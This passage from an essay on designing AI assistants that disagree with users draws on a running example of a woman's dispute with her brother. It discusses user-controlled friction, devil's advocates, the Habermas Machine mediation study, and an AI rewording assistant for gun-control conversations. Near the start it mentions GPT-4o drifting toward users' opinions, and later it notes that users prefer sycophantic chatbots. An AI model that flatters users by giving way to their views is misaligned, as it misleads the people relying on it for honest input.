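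Finally, independent people may change their own minds. If Maya persuades the stranger that her brother has taken advantage of her, he may treat his own siblings differently. Nemeth thinks the chance of persuading a dissenter is part of what makes real disagreement stimulating. Chatbots can give way too, as GPT-4o did when it drifted toward users' opinions, but giving way to please someone isn't learning from them. An assistant that remembered Maya's argument could use it in later conversations with her, but the stranger could also act on it in his own life.

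### Who can switch it off

Even a well-built challenge is useless if people avoid it. In the design experiment, students could protect parts of their work from the agent's second round of objections, and 11 of the 15 did. They mostly protected particular ideas, such as using a chatbot, but one protected the principle "prioritize efficiency". With this option, a user can keep a value from being questioned while appearing to welcome criticism.

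People also find ways around friction that they can't switch off. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots required prompts of at least 20 words. One participant padded ordinary requests with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written earlier. Kocaballi and colleagues noticed that the one designer who copied the AI's answers word for word also rejected every form of friction. They suggest that people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. This fits the finding that users given a choice of chatbots prefer the sycophantic one, but a single designer is very little evidence for their claim.

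Healthy value change requires that the person can steer it, so Maya should still be able to turn the disagreement off. A good compromise would be to let her choose the terms while she is calm. She could decide that the assistant will question her before it helps with any message ending a relationship, and that turning this feature off takes effect the next day. She would keep control but couldn't escape an objection the moment it began to hurt. The delay would do little to protect her if she could open another company's assistant.

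Disagreement from independent people is harder to turn off than built-in disagreement. Maya can't get everyone she knows to stop disagreeing with her about her brother, and some of them will bring it up without asking whether she wants to be challenged that day.

### Putting people in touch

Designers can also leave the disagreeing to people and use technology to bring them together. The Catholic Church did something similar without technology when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood. From 1587 until it abolished the traditional post in 1983, the Church had appointed a devil's advocate to argue against candidates. For Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. By Nemeth's account in Spirituality & Health, the Church listened and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that Hitchens improved the Church's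 scrutiny anyway, but a single case isn't enough to check this.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built by researchers at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selects the one that would do best in a vote. Members then criticize that statement, and the system revises it in response.

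Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The most successful statements included minority criticisms while respecting the majority's view. An online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population produced similar results.

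The machine had a modest advantage over human mediators, who weren't professionals. Agreement also isn't always an improvement, since a minority may give way because it is outnumbered. But the opinions belonged to real people, and the machine could only work with what they had written. It tailored its statements to the whole group at once, so no member received a version made to please them alone.

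Before the Meeting's *Conviction by Proxy* stresses Nemeth's view that dissenters must actually hold their view and present it with conviction. The Habermas Machine meets the first condition, but it may lose some conviction when it turns an angry objection into a balanced sentence. Members also write to the machine rather than to each other, so they miss the chance to answer back or become friends.

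Another design keeps people in direct conversation. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired people who disagreed about gun control to chat online. In some pairs, a language model suggested ways to reword a message so that the other person would feel understood, and the writer could ignore the suggestions. People reported better conversations and became more willing to respect their opponents' right to a view, but their opinions on gun policy didn't shift. The approach seems ineffective for changing minds, but it would still be useful to Maya and her brother, whose first problem is that they are about to stop talking.

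A mediator could ask each of them to write down what the loan meant, and then show them where their accounts differ. He might mention the rent and explain why he called the money a gift. Maya could question him about it through the mediator or in person. If he refused to take part, the mediator would have only her account, and she would again have to guess what he would say.
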